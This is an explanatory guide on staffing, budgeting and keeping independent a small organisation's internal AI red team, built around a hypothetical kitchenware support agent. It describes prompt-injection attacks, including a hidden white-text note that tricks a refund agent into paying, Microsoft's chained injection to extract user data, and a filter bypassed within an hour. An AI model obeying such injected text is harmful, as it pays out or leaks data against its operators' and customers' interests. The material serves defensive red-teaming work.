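# How a Small Organisation Sets Up an Internal AI Red Team

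## What an internal AI red team is and what it attacks

An internal AI red team is a group of employees who attack their own organisation's AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an outsider does. They might try to make a chatbot reveal another customer's address, or make a purchasing assistant pay a false invoice. Afterwards they show colleagues how the attack worked so the colleagues can change the system.

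Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red team" to a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Cold War simulations in the United States used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. Microsoft formally established an AI red team in 2018, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The term reached a much wider public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make eight language models (programs that produce a likely continuation of a text) misbehave. In a commentary on that event, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already treated the meaning of the term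 as unsettled.

### Three conditions

A workable definition of an internal AI red team is a team that has permission to act as an attacker. It picks something a hostile person would want, looks for a way to get it, and reports the results to people who can change the system.

All three appear in the *red team* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, which describes people authorised to emulate an adversary in order to improve security. A University at Albany (2019) glossary also includes using the results to inform or improve defences in its definition of red teaming. The third condition matters because an attack on its own repairs nothing. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) says that red teaming only attempts to measure security. A chatbot that leaks addresses will keep leaking them after the demonstration until somebody edits the code. That person doesn't have to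 be on the red team. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes.

An internal red team needs permission for its attacks, because an employee who attacks a system without permission is committing an intrusion, just as an outsider would be. The rules of engagement record that permission in writing and set limits on what the team may attack and how.

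Several related activities share some of these features. A penetration test is a time-limited search for exploitable flaws in a defined system, often by a contractor. It uses many of the same attacks as a red team, and the line between the two is blurry, but a red team starts from an attacker's goal and tests whatever systems an attacker could use to reach it. A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they report, so the company does not choose who looks or when. An audit checks whether the company follows a rule, so the company can pass even if the rule leaves a security gap.

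Quality testing checks whether the system works for people who use it as intended. Benchmark evaluation runs a fixed set of questions through a model and scores the answers, which makes it good for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from red teaming because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody has already thought of, while red teaming takes far more human effort and can find new ones. A benchmark might show which of two models refuses more harmful requests, but not whether a particular company's refund tool accepts another customer's order number.

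Real cases can be harder to classify, such as a developer who spends an afternoon attacking a feature she wrote herself. Her manager has agreed to it and she can change the code, but whether she takes the attacker's side depends on what she tries. If she retries the inputs she had in mind while writing the feature, she is checking her own work. If she tries to steal a refund, she is red teaming, though with a handicap that the Albany glossary lists as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's view of the world. Even then, the company does not have a red team, because nobody is assigned to continue the work after that afternoon.

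A scanner that runs known attack prompts against every new build fails the third condition if nobody reads the output. It has no feedback loop, and Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming without one "performative". The scanner may also fail the first condition. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), automated approaches blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, and a fixed list of prompts with a pass rate looks more like a benchmark. The company could easily add a feedback loop by letting a successful attack stop the build, so that a developer has to look. The scanner would then serve as a regression test, rerunning stored attacks whenever the system changes, but someone would still have to think of the attacks.

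A red team is internal only if its members are employees, so a contractor's yearly test doesn't qualify even if it meets all three conditions. This matters because CSET regards red-team results as a snapshot under specific conditions, and an AI system changes whenever someone edits its instructions or switches to a newer model. An employee who hears about a change can attack it the next day. Outside testers have other advantages, especially independence.

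### One email through a support agent

A hypothetical company sells kitchenware online and has 60 employees, 20 of them engineers. Its customers' emails go to an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer. The agent reads the emails, searches help articles, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100.

On Monday a customer writes that order 4417, a $38 teapot, arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for her money back. The company's software first assembles a prompt, the text the model will receive. The prompt opens with the system prompt, a page of the company's standing instructions on the agent's role, the refund policy and the available tools. The software pastes the customer's email below these instructions.

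The model can only produce text, so it acts by writing requests for the software to carry out. It first requests a search of the help articles for "damaged on arrival", and the software adds the two best matches to the prompt. The model then requests the record of order 4417. The software fetches it with the agent's own credential, a secret key that gives access to every customer's orders, and adds the record to the prompt. Next the model requests a refund of $38. The refund service checks that the amount does not exceed $100 and pays. The model writes a polite reply, the software sends it, and a log keeps the email, the articles, the tool calls and their results.

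By the time the model requests the refund, it is working from one continuous text that contains the company's rules, a stranger's email, two articles and an order record. This matters because the model has no internal distinction between data and instructions, as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

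The title refers to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor who types a command can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that measures such as filtering the input and training models to rank some instructions above others can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. The NCSC considers it very possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness in language models as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

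Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email. Suppose a man emails the kitchenware company about a late parcel and adds a note in white letters on a white background. The note imitates the billing department's style and says his order qualifies for a $100 goodwill refund and needs no further checks. The software pastes the note into the prompt with everything else. If the model continues the text as though the note were genuine, it requests the refund, and the refund service pays it because it checks only the amount.

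Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a scammer's email carries hidden instructions that make a mail-summarising assistant output a malicious link. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Isle of Man government's Cyber Security Centre, warns businesses about agents with access to email and business systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it safest to assume that a model given untrusted input may output anything. Limiting the damage then depends on the software around the model. In the example company, the refund service's code enforces the $100 ceiling regardless of what the model writes. The rule that only damaged or missing goods qualify is in the system prompt, and *AI security testing*, guidance from the volunteer security community OWASP AI Exchange, warns that nothing enforces such a rule against injection.

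Each part of the agent therefore gives a red team something to attack:

| Part | What the team would try |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Find rules that exist only as text, such as the refund policy, and get the model to break them |
| Email text | Hide instructions in the message or in a quoted earlier reply |
| Help articles | Plant instructions in an article, with whatever editing access an attacker could realistically get |
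| Tool calls | Send requests straight to the order and refund services, without the model, and see what they accept |
| Credentials | Use one customer's email to obtain another customer's order |
| Logs | Look for private data that too many people can read, and for actions that leave no record |

Sending requests straight to the refund service involves no trickery with language, so some people would not call it AI red teaming. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming has to include such attacks, because attackers target the weakest link, whether or not it is the AI. A literature review they cite covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning for vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The review covers only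 published work, which may differ from what red teams do in practice.

Microsoft's team attacks both. It found that an attacker could use a malicious file to reach internal resources through an outdated video library in one AI product. In another operation, the team discovered the names of internal functions by prompting the model in a language with little training text. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A chain of steps like this, from an attacker's first access to the damage, is called an attack path.

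### The dispute over breadth

Sources agree less about which harms an AI red team should cover. Sinha and colleagues see emulating adversaries as the defining feature of red teaming. They want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, but one that could also cover psychological harm, with advice from psychologists. The OWASP AI Exchange limits its testing guidance to security but acknowledges that red teaming can extend further.

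Other definitions start with the model's output. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, the term had become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing" by the 2024 DEF CON conference. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers user safety, operator security, trust and performance gaps. NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* leaves out the adversary and covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often with its developers. Microsoft's testers also play users who mean no harm. They have talked to a chatbot as a person in distress, and they have asked an image generator for secretaries and bosses, 50 times per prompt, to see which gender it depicted. Practitioners also describe the work differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one described simulating hostile hackers and another described something close to content moderation.

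Majumdar and colleagues object that most of this work looks at a finished model. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking and want it done at two levels. The lower level tests the model, and the upper level examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At maintenance, it asks whether anyone would notice a slow decline in the system's behaviour, and at retirement, what happens to the stored data. Managers and lawyers take part as well as engineers. The aim is to learn what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, and they put little value on collecting clever "gotcha" flags.

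At the kitchenware company, for example, somebody could have asked at the design stage why the agent may pay refunds without a person's approval. If there was no good reason, the company could have left out the refund tool, and the hidden note about a goodwill payment could not have triggered a refund. A tester who spends a week on prompts after launch may never ask that question.

The proposal's logic is stronger than its evidence. Majumdar and colleagues argue from history and systems theory, and they report no trial in which the wider examination found more than a narrow one. They also concede that cybersecurity practice may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and that their scheme requires organisational change. One engineer with a day a week would struggle to carry out its seven stages and coordinate a cross-functional group.

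The disagreement seems to be about whether a red team studies hostile people or harm in general. A small team probably does best to study only hostile people but count a wide range of harms. A customer who goads the agent into writing abuse, then posts the screenshot, is an attacker, and the case belongs to the team even though nothing was stolen. An agent that misquotes the returns policy to an honest customer is a matter for quality testing. Complaints from honest users tend to reveal such mistakes, but nobody discovers that a hidden instruction works until somebody tries one. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it, so a company that divides the work this way has to assign those failures to somebody else. The design question about refunds from Majumdar and colleagues is worth borrowing whatever one thinks of their other stages,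 since asking it takes an hour.

### What "small" means, and how much evidence there is

A small team has one to four people, often part-time, who also do other work in the same company. Hardly anyone has published an account of such a team. The Microsoft paper draws on more than 80 operations and has 26 authors, more than the number of engineers in the example company. The best practices in OWASP's guide come partly from five unnamed "influential AI organizations". The guide's advice to start small refers to a first project on the most critical applications, which applies to a large bank as well as a shop. After the 2023 event, CSET noted that many companies lack the money and security talent of Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. In 2025, it noted that companies in general publish little about how they test.

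Some of what the large companies report should apply to organisations of any size. Prompt injection, for example, depends on how language models process text, not on how many people a company employs. Microsoft's testers also found that simple, handwritten attacks often work as well as attacks computed from the model's internals, which take a lot of resources and usually require full access to the model. This is one company's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it is encouraging for a team without a research laboratory. Lessons about organisation apply less well to small organisations, because Microsoft can leave the fix to a separate product team, whereas in a company with 20 engineers the person who finds a flaw may also have to fix it.

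## The people and time a small team needs

In 2009, members of a secure coding mailing list argued over whether small companies could afford a security group. Chandra (2009), in *Positive impact of an SSG*, claimed that a dedicated software security group was not cost-effective for 95% of the organisations that write code. He and his colleagues had therefore built their model of software security around the functions someone must fulfil, wherever that person sits in the company. Migues (2009), replying in the same thread, called the 95% a guess and said that any organisation that wants to succeed can afford to put someone in charge.

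A company with 20 engineers can cover the four jobs in an AI red team without creating four new posts. It needs someone who can attack software, someone who understands the AI application, someone who knows what would hurt the business, and an owner with authority over fixes.

### Four roles, fewer people

Published guides tend to recommend more. OWASP lists seven essential competencies, from the architecture of generative AI to social science and technical writing, and says that a robust team works with the model risk, enterprise risk, information security and incident response departments "at minimum". Few companies of 60 people have any of those departments. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes a smaller core team, made up of someone who plans and conducts the attacks and an expert on the AI system. The institute lets organisations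 adapt that structure to their size.

*Red Team Roles*, a job description from the established red team at GitLab, which makes software for developers, gives a fair idea of the skills the attacking role needs. It requires experience of exploiting flaws in at least two of four areas: web applications, cloud services, employees' computers and the software supply chain. Candidates must also write scripts, read other people's code, explain complicated things clearly and think like an attacker. None of the requirements concerns language models, because GitLab's red team attacks the whole company. For the kitchenware company's support agent, experience with web applications is probably the most useful of the four, since the refund and order services are ordinary software.

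Google's experience suggests that an engineer with that background can learn the AI part on the job. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, call a strong attacker mindset the most critical asset and write that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics. They compare attacking a model to social engineering, the manipulation of people, because the attacker persuades a system whose responses vary between attempts. This favours people who are patient and good with words, which also fits Microsoft's experience that simple handwritten attacks often work.

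The second role is for someone who knows how the application assembles its prompt, which tools the model can call and what each credential gives access to. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. A small company therefore needs to understand its own product more than it needs to understand how the model was trained. At the kitchenware company, the obvious person is the developer who wrote the code that connects the model to the refund service.

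The two engineers may not know which failures would do the most harm. The head of customer support knows how often people ask for goodwill refunds and which excuses staff accept. The bookkeeper knows how many false $100 payments could go out before the monthly accounts revealed them. The team can borrow them for half a day when it chooses its targets and another half-day when it rates the severity of each finding. AISI Japan brings in domain experts at about the same points, and suggests using outsiders if the organisation has none, such as doctors and medical lawyers for a healthcare system. A small company can likewise buy a day of legal advice without adding a lawyer to the team.

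The owner needs little time but a lot of authority. They have to sign the permission to attack, take engineers off other work, delay a release when a finding is bad enough, and decide whether to accept the risk that remains after a fix. AISI Japan puts the manager responsible for the AI system in charge of improvement plans and wants an executive to oversee the whole exercise. After its covert operations, GitLab gathers the leaders concerned for 45 to 60 minutes, partly to confirm who owns each recommendation. The kitchenware company could give this role to its head of engineering, because a contractor can advise on a fix but can't order a busy colleague to make it.

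One person can hold several of these roles. The owner of a small firm may know its margins and customers well enough to judge the harm herself. A developer with security experience can both attack the agent and explain it, though the drawback is that she would be testing her own work. AISI Japan also wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager who runs the system, which rules out an owner who attacks his own product and then approves the result. Two engineers, an owner and a few days of other people's time can fill all the roles without that conflict.

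### How GitLab and Google set up theirs

GitLab's red team began in July 2019 with three engineers and one manager, spread across the United States, Australia and Europe. According to GitLab's *Stealth operations* (2023), they started by writing down what they were doing, why, and which rules they would follow, though they were tempted to go straight to secret operations modelled on advanced attackers. Having this in writing was especially important because they worked in different time zones. They also met the incident responders, engineers and IT staff, and read whatever documentation, operating instructions and architecture diagrams they could find.

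Then they attacked whatever looked weak. They wrote scripts to map the company's systems, scanned publicly accessible cloud resources, and searched for leaked passwords and keys. When they found a vulnerability, they exploited it and filed a report to prevent it from recurring. GitLab later concluded that this "wasn't quite Red Teaming", because it gave the company's defenders no practice in detecting and responding to a real attack.

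That objection is weaker for a company without full-time defenders. GitLab's *Security Department Gearing Ratios* sets a baseline of 12 people for round-the-clock incident response, four in each of three regions. The kitchenware company has 20 engineers and nobody watching alerts at night. GitLab's early phase, when a few people learned the systems and reported what they could break, is a better model for the company than GitLab's later operations.

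Those later operations also took much more time. GitLab's first purple team exercise, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together, took about three months to set up and run. The teams spent part of that time agreeing on rules and writing procedures and templates. The attack itself was small. They replayed the leak of an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it into an account, and checked whether alerts fired and the logs showed everything the intruder had done.

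Some exercises became quick once procedures were in place. GitLab's handbook describes rapid joint exercises that last one to two weeks and begin when the company's threat researchers report something new. Covert operations, which only a few trusted employees know about, typically last three to six months, and some run continuously, according to GitLab's *Red Team Stealth Operations*. In one three-month operation, the team spent most of its time researching the attackers it wanted to imitate and building the means to imitate them.

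These are calendar durations, and GitLab does not say how many hours of work went into them. Roughly, three engineers working full time for a quarter would use about 165 person-days (one person-day is one working day of one person), while two people spending one to two weeks on a rapid exercise would use 10 to 20. A part-time team can run the rapid exercise several times a year, but a single covert operation of the longer kind could take up its entire year.

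GitLab also adds people cheaply through Club Red, a programme that lets any employee bring the red team an idea for breaking in. *Opportunistic Attacks* explains that the idea often comes from what the employee knows through their own work. The red team helps develop it, and the employee can join in the attack. GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates* lists Club Red as one of four routes to a first foothold, alongside dedicated research, opportunistic hunting and exercises that start with a trusted insider letting the attackers in.

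GitLab has not said how many employees take part in Club Red or how many working attacks it has produced, so the case for it rests on its logic and the little effort it takes. The logic seems sound, and may be stronger in a small company, where everyone can know who the red team is. For example, a support employee at the kitchenware company has read thousands of refund requests. She might know that the warehouse forwards damage reports in a fixed format and that colleagues approve anything that looks like one. An engineer could take days to discover this, and a forged report in that format would be a good first attack on the agent. If she helped to send it, the written permission would have to cover her too.

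A small company could not build Google's setup, but the reasoning behind it still applies. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe a dedicated AI red team that works alongside the company's traditional red team. Some attacks on AI first require access to an internal system, so the traditional team may break in and the AI team take over from there. The AI team also uses work from Google's threat researchers, its content abuse specialists and the scientists at Google DeepMind. The article doesn't include headcount or hours, and Google sells security services, so it has reason to present its own practice well. But Fabian and Rosenblatt, like Sinha and colleagues, want attacks on AI combined with attacks on ordinary software, and two engineers working together can do that as readily as two departments.

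### Three engineers for two weeks

*The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do*, a first-person account, describes an effort much closer to the size in question. The author describes taking three engineers off feature work for two weeks to attack a system that summarised documents and answered questions about them for financial firms. This is a single report that nobody appears to have verified, and it names neither the company nor the product.

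He chose a senior engineer who had built most of the AI integration, a mid-level engineer with a background in security, and a junior engineer he picked for her creativity and willingness to break things. The first two fit the roles of application expert and attacker. The third had no speciality, and her inclusion slightly supports the view that temperament matters. All three worked as ordinary users with valid accounts, on a copy of the system filled with invented data. The two who had not built the system could not see its source code.

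The engineers got past the filter against obvious injections within an hour. Their most instructive finding for staffing was a gap in ordinary access control. The software checked a user's permission to see a document when the user directly asked for a report on it. It skipped that check when the model requested the report on the user's behalf, so the engineers could get reports on other people's documents. Finding such a gap takes some knowledge of how the application routes requests, as well as skill at misleading a model. The account does not say which engineer found it.

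The author had an uncomfortable conversation with the product leadership before he got the two weeks. He persuaded them by arguing that a leak of customers' personal data would threaten the whole business. He had not asked for time to fix the problems found in the audit, so his engineers ended up fixing critical flaws while trying to deliver the features already planned. He advises setting aside a few weeks of engineering time for fixes before the testing starts. The audit took about 30 person-days, and the repairs may well have taken as many again.

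### A year in person-days

The kitchenware company can estimate whether it has enough staff time to keep up such work for a year. The estimate assumes that one engineer spends 50% of her time on the red team, that the developer who built the agent spends 20%, and that each works 220 days a year. Together they have 110 + 44 = 154 person-days. Another company would need to use its own numbers.

Training, meetings and administration take 20% of that time, which leaves 123 days. The team also spends two days a month running its regression tests and looking into any attacks that succeed, which takes another 24 days and leaves about 99 for attacks.

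A focused exercise takes 12 person-days: two to choose the target and agree on the limits, six to test, two to write up the findings, and two to retest by repeating the attack with variants after the fix. At that rate the team can run eight exercises a year. A first look at an unfamiliar system could easily take 20 person-days, and the team could run four exercises of that length a year, but not quite five.

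Twelve days is well under half of what the three-engineer audit used, so the exercise needs a narrow question, such as "Can a customer's email trigger a refund the customer isn't owed?", rather than a broad one like "Is the agent secure?" The split between the two engineers works if the half-time engineer spends eight days on each exercise and runs all the regression tests, while the developer spends four days. A support manager who spends two half-days on each exercise adds another eight days a year, borrowed from other work and not counted in any red-team budget.

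The team will run fewer exercises in the first year because it also has to prepare. GitLab's engineers began with rules, introductions and reading, and the kitchenware company would also need a test copy of its agent with invented customers and orders. If this preparation takes 25 days, the team will have time for six exercises. Automated tools might save some time, mainly in the regression tests.

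Part-time work also makes an exercise take longer. Seven-tenths of a person is 3.5 person-days a week, so an exercise of 12 person-days takes nearly three and a half weeks, even if the two do nothing else in their red-team hours. The agent's instructions could change before they finish. It seems better to save up the days and use them together, with the half-time engineer working on nothing else for most of two weeks. A single block of time is also harder for other managers to take back than scattered afternoons.

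### Is that a normal amount of staff?

Companies do not seem to publish how many AI red teamers they employ per developer. The nearest figures come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a recurring study of how companies organise software security. Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) reports that the central software security group had 13 people on average, with an average of one member for every 73 developers.

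Figures from later editions are harder to interpret. On its page about BSIMM15, Synopsys counts 11,100 security professionals and 270,000 developers in 121 organisations, or one security professional for every 24 developers. Staffing has not necessarily tripled since 2019, because the two ratios are calculated differently. The 2019 figure averages companies' ratios and covers only the central group, whereas the later one divides total developers by total security professionals and may include security staff outside that group. The newest edition, which Black Duck (2026) announced in February, covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers, but the announcement does not give the number of security staff. One for every 24 developers is therefore the most recent ratio that can be calculated from the published totals, and it covers security work as a whole.

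For 20 engineers, the older ratio works out to about 0.3 of a person and the newer one to about 0.8. The kitchenware company plans to assign 0.7 of a person to AI red teaming alone. That is generous by the standard of these companies, especially as somebody also has to manage passwords, install updates and look after laptops. But the average participant in the newest edition has about 2,000 developers, and much of the work, such as learning how an agent's tools fit together, takes about as long in a small company as in a large one. A small company therefore has to devote a larger share of its people to it.

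Rules of thumb for smaller firms cover security staff in general. *The First Security Hire Rule of Thumb* (2024) quotes Michael Graham's advice to make the first full-time security hire at between 30 and 100 employees, and warns that headcount alone misses much of what matters. A recruitment press release on Hunt Scanlon's site suggests three to five security staff at about $50 million in revenue, though recruiters have an interest in higher numbers. The kitchenware company, with 60 employees, may have just made its first security hire or may not have made one yet. If it hasn't, the half-time red teamer will be the nearest thing it has to a security department, and colleagues will bring her suspicious emails and customer questionnaires.

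### What gives way first

Urgent product work will probably be the first thing to take time away from the red team. Both engineers have other jobs with deadlines, and nobody outside the team notices if an exercise starts a month late. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, describes a similar problem in security teams, which tend to be lean and get less of their most valuable work done when they are constantly sorting through incidents and findings. The table shows how the assumed plan changes if the half-time engineer can give only 30% of her time, and if she leaves and nobody replaces her.

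| | As planned | Slips to 30% | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days promised | 154 | 110 | 44 |
| After training and administration (20%) | 123 | 88 | 35 |
| After regression tests (24 days) | 99 | 64 | 11 |
| Exercises of 12 days | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Exercises of 20 days | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If one engineer loses one day a week, the team can run only five of its eight exercises, because the regression tests still take 24 days. The owner can guard against this by putting the exercises in the same plan as product releases and requiring anyone who wants to cancel an exercise to ask. Emergencies will still happen, and in a small company some of them will rightly take priority.

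The last column shows how much depends on one person. If the half-time engineer leaves, her colleague can keep the stored attacks running but won't have enough time left over in a full year to complete a single exercise. In practice the loss would be worse, because she would also take with her the memory of what she tried and why it failed. Shared notes help, and so does having both people take part in every exercise, even when one could do it faster alone. A third engineer who joins once or twice a year would also give the company someone to promote.

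A team that avoids both problems can still produce more findings than its colleagues can fix. If each of the eight exercises yields three findings and each finding takes three days to fix, the fixes take 72 person-days a year, under 2% of the time of 20 engineers. But the work falls on the people who maintain the agent. If there are two of them, it takes about a sixth of their year, and one of them already spends a day a week on the red team. When fixes fall behind, the owner should postpone the next exercise and spend its twelve days on fixes, since adding to a backlog that nobody can work through does little for security.

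### Companies too small for a standing team

Available engineering time is a better guide than employee numbers to when a team stops making sense. By the same arithmetic, one engineer at 30% has 66 days a year, of which about 29 remain after administration and regression tests, enough for two exercises. At 20%, there isn't enough time for even one. A company that can't promise roughly a third of one engineer's time, and name a second person who could step in, would have a team that spends most of its time on administration and regression tests. Companies with fewer than about ten engineers will often be in that position, but so will larger ones whose engineers are always working to a deadline.

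A small organisation can still do the work in separate pieces. *Your Startup Doesn't Need a Security Team. It Needs a Security Champion* (2017), an unverified account of a financial-news startup with eight engineers and no security staff, recommends choosing the engineer who already asks awkward questions about malformed input, then giving that engineer time, training and protection from other demands. It reports that this caught real problems. The account predates AI agents, but the arrangement carries over if the champion gets the time and not just the title.

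The champion can schedule exercises around changes to the system. AISI Japan recommends running the first exercise before release and further ones when something relevant changes, such as the system prompt. *Red Teaming*, a web page of practical notes, proposes a sprint of one to two weeks before any AI feature ships and a manual session every quarter. The page gives no evidence for this schedule, and four sessions a year may be too many for a company of this size.

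A workable minimum might consist of these things:

- an owner, probably the founder or head of engineering, who signs one page of permission and limits and can order fixes
- a named engineer who did not build the AI feature, and a second who knows where the notes and stored attacks are
- one 12-day exercise before the agent first goes live or gains a new power, and one more each year
- a short list of stored attacks that someone runs after every change, at a cost of about half a day a month
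- time for repairs, which the owner reserves before each exercise begins

In a year with two exercises, this comes to 24 days of attacks and six of regression tests. With the same 20% for training and administration, the total is about 38 person-days, or 17% of one engineer's year, not counting repairs. Unlike the earlier plan, this one fits within 20% of an engineer's time because the list of stored attacks is much shorter. With a shorter list, the company would notice fewer of the old weaknesses that return.

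If nobody inside can attack software, AISI Japan advises letting a third party plan and conduct the attacks. This replaces staff time with a fee, but the company still needs its owner and someone who can explain the application to the third party. A company that can spare neither the 38 days nor the fee can instead give the agent less power. At the kitchenware company, the agent could draft each refund for a person to approve. Approval would take the support staff a few minutes per refund, but an attacker who hid a note in an email would then have to fool a person as well as the agent.

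## How independent the team can be, and when to bring in outsiders

A red teamer in a company of 60 people has lunch with the colleagues whose work she attacks, and one of their managers may decide her pay, so she will never be as independent as an outside auditor. But independence has four separate parts: who chooses the targets, who does the testing, who rates the findings and who can delay a release. A small company can make some of these independent with little effort or money.

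### Targets, tests, ratings and releases

The choice of targets limits what the team can find. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks help them test the doors, but may make staff suspicious if the testers try to talk their way in. If the bank worries most about its staff being fooled but has equipped the testers to pick locks, a test that finds no problems gives it a false sense of security.

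The people who choose the targets bring their own ideas of what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate collections of attack prompts. Their professional background shaped whether they saw red teaming as open exploration or as a classification task, and their ideas of risk led them to overlook the context and the particular user. At the kitchenware company, a developer might want to know whether the agent reveals its system prompt, while the head of support might worry about false refunds.

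A single meeting is enough to secure the red team's independence in choosing targets. The half-time red teamer draws up the list with the head of support, and the owner signs it. Product managers may add a target, but anyone who wants to remove one has to write down why.

Someone who did not build the system should do the testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, who is on a red team and what instructions they receive can significantly change the results. The kitchenware company's plan already gives most of the testing to an engineer who did not build the agent. But she spends the other half of her week writing product code, so she may sometimes test features she worked on.

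The developer who has to fix a flaw has a reason to rate it as minor, and the red teamer who spent six days on it has a reason to rate it as serious. The head of support and the bookkeeper have neither reason. They can rate the damage before anyone estimates how long the repair would take, so that the prospect of a long repair doesn't lower the rating.

The power to delay a release is the hardest part of independence to secure. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that red teaming in industry is rarely a standalone activity and has to compete for time and attention within release cycles. CSET, in its advice to small and medium enterprises, considers independent review boards infeasible for them. The founder and the head of engineering both want the product to ship, and nobody above them is impartial.

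Before the test begins, however, they can agree on what would delay the release. For example, they might agree to delay it if a customer can use an email to get a refund they aren't owed. People find it easier to accept such a rule while they still expect to pass. The founder can break it later, but would have to do so openly.

### An engineer's own feature, and a manager's launch date

Suppose the red teamer has built a feature that lets the agent change delivery addresses, and nobody else has time to run a full exercise on it. The head of support can set the attacker's goal, such as getting someone else's parcel sent to a new address, so that the red teamer doesn't test only the dangers she already had in mind. A colleague with no red-team experience can then spend half a day attacking the feature before the red teamer explains how it works. Afterwards she attacks it herself, starting with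 the shortcuts she remembers taking, which no outsider would know about.

In this arrangement, other people choose the target, rate the findings and decide on the release, so only the testing is compromised. That is probably good enough for a minor feature. If the feature could do serious harm, the company has a good reason to pay an outsider to test it for a few days.

A tester whose manager is responsible for the launch date is in a worse position. She may have chosen the targets and tested them freely, but she knows that a serious finding will cause problems for her manager. This could easily happen at the kitchenware company, because the head of engineering is the natural person to run the red team and is also responsible for most launches. The founder should decide whether to delay any release that the head of engineering has promised to deliver. The tester should send her findings to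 both of them at the same time, so that nobody can soften them before the founder reads them.

If the founder has promised a release date, the company cannot secure this part of the team's independence at all. It can still set the conditions for release in advance and send a copy of the findings to a board member or adviser, who can at least ask awkward questions.

### What 17 red teamers in China described

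The best evidence of such pressures comes from *Organization Matters*, for which Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li conducted 17 semi-structured interviews with people who worked in or close to generative AI red teaming in China. The researchers recruited the first participants through social media and asked them to suggest others.

Of the 17 participants, five were internal red teamers and three were engineers who doubled as red teamers. Five researched red teaming at universities, and two worked as outsourced testers. The others were a product manager and an outside expert on risk and crisis management. Only two participants were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Eleven described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before public release.

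Ren, Cheon and Li identify three kinds of obstacle, including organisational resistance, which is a refusal to make the substantial changes that a serious finding calls for. One outsourced tester recalled that his boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another outsourced tester's team was testing weather-prediction software when it got into the back end, the part users don't see, and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. The leaders at first thought the team's fabricated disaster reports might make good promotional material. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no means of repairing the flaw.

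Organisational inertia means that a red team finds few flaws in an unsafe system because of how the organisation has set the team up. One researcher said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws along the same lines, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". The crisis expert recalled a manager who told the team to use its imagination, reasoning that engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. That assumption is risky for a small company because documented attacks are the easiest for outsiders to try.

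The paper uses "mediocracy" for an organisation that accepts the findings but removes only the worst harms, usually to avoid trouble with regulators. A participant at an e-commerce company said it would avoid being the least compliant in the industry and aim to be the second least. Another participant worked on a social media platform where AI writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four members of his team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and they discussed only those keywords. The paper's table of participants lists his red team as having 50 members, so the four were presumably one unit of it. Even a diligent team that works this way may never check whether the AI could reveal a user's address.

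Red teams also tended to be junior. One consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. A small company can't do much to enlarge its red team, but it can give the job to an engineer whose colleagues already listen to her.

The interviews cannot show how common any of this is, because the sample is small and some participants recruited others. The breakdown by type of organisation covers only 15 of the 17 participants. All of them worked in China, and at least one tested against a list of several thousand sensitive terms that government agencies had helped to compile. The study concentrates on harmful content. It excluded two people who red-teamed AI in textile factories, because the danger there was substandard cloth rather than harm to users.

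A team that looks for false refunds may therefore meet less resistance, because a bookkeeper can count the money lost, while colleagues can argue at length over whether a comment is offensive. But resistance in the study grew when a fix threatened the product's design, and fixing a refund agent could threaten its design too.

### What insiders and outsiders each do better

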